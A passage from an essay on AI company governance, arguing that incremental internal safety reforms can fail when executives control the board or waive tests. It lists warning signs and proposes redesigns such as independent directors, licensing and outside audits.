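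If executives control the board, the manager's page in month 10 goes to people who won't act on it. Better reports can't fix that, and the remedy is to change who appoints the directors or give an outside body the right to intervene, as the attorneys general did at OpenAI. Staff rarely have the power to do either, but their records can help owners, regulators or courts that do.

Owners who reward speed cause a similar problem. Investors pay for enormous amounts of computing and expect a return, so executives may treat every safeguard as something to remove once attention moves elsewhere. Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, which will add shareholders its founders did not choose. Requiring a written reason to repeal a safeguard offers little protection if "we were falling behind" is always accepted. In that situation, a rule that binds all competitors is more useful than a better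 rule at one company.

Capabilities can also change faster than a yearly cycle, and several new models arrive while the manager works through her sequence. Anthropic also published five versions of its own policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a yearly reviewer would have to check its conduct against five texts. Companies can speed up small reforms by tying them to events, such as a new model or a failed test, instead of dates. But Lindblom's argument depends on mistakes doing little enough harm that they can be corrected, and if a model could become dangerous within a single cycle, a company may not learn from its mistakes in time.

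Redesign could mean independent directors whom executives cannot remove, a regulator that licenses the most capable models, or a law requiring outside testing and embedded evaluators, as Amodei has proposed. Some states have started making changes of this kind. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

Redesign takes time, companies lobby against it, and a hastily written law can lock in the wrong tests for years. Lindblom argued in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one. His argument supports beginning with small reforms at a company whose leaders still respond to evidence. The company can make these reforms, such as adding a field to its access system, while legislators debate, so his argument is a poor reason to oppose a law.

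### Signs that reform has become a substitute

A small reform does harm if executives use it to turn down a larger one. They might tell a legislator that outside audits are unnecessary because the company has just set up an internal team. Staff who built that team can reasonably ask whether it has ever changed a decision.

The records usually contain other signs. If executives approved all 14 of last year's requests to skip a test, the test is optional in practice. If auditors report the same gap for a third year and management answers with a third action plan, management is writing plans instead of fixing the gap. When managers keep extending a trial without a decision, probably nobody intends to adopt it. Staff should also compare what each revision of a policy adds with what it removes. If a revision adds reports but removes other duties, the company may become more transparent about its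 risks while doing less to control them.

Scope is another warning, because a company's percentages can look better each year while its most capable research models remain outside every audit.

The manager can decide in month 1 what would count as failure, so that she doesn't fool herself later. She might write that the check has failed if, after twelve months, the company has never held a model back to wait for a test result, or if executives have waived the tests for more than a third of models. If either happens, she should stop asking for small improvements. She can instead take the year's figures to the board's safety committee and ask for a rule that executives cannot waive. If the company has broken the law or its own published policy, she can also use the protected reporting channels.
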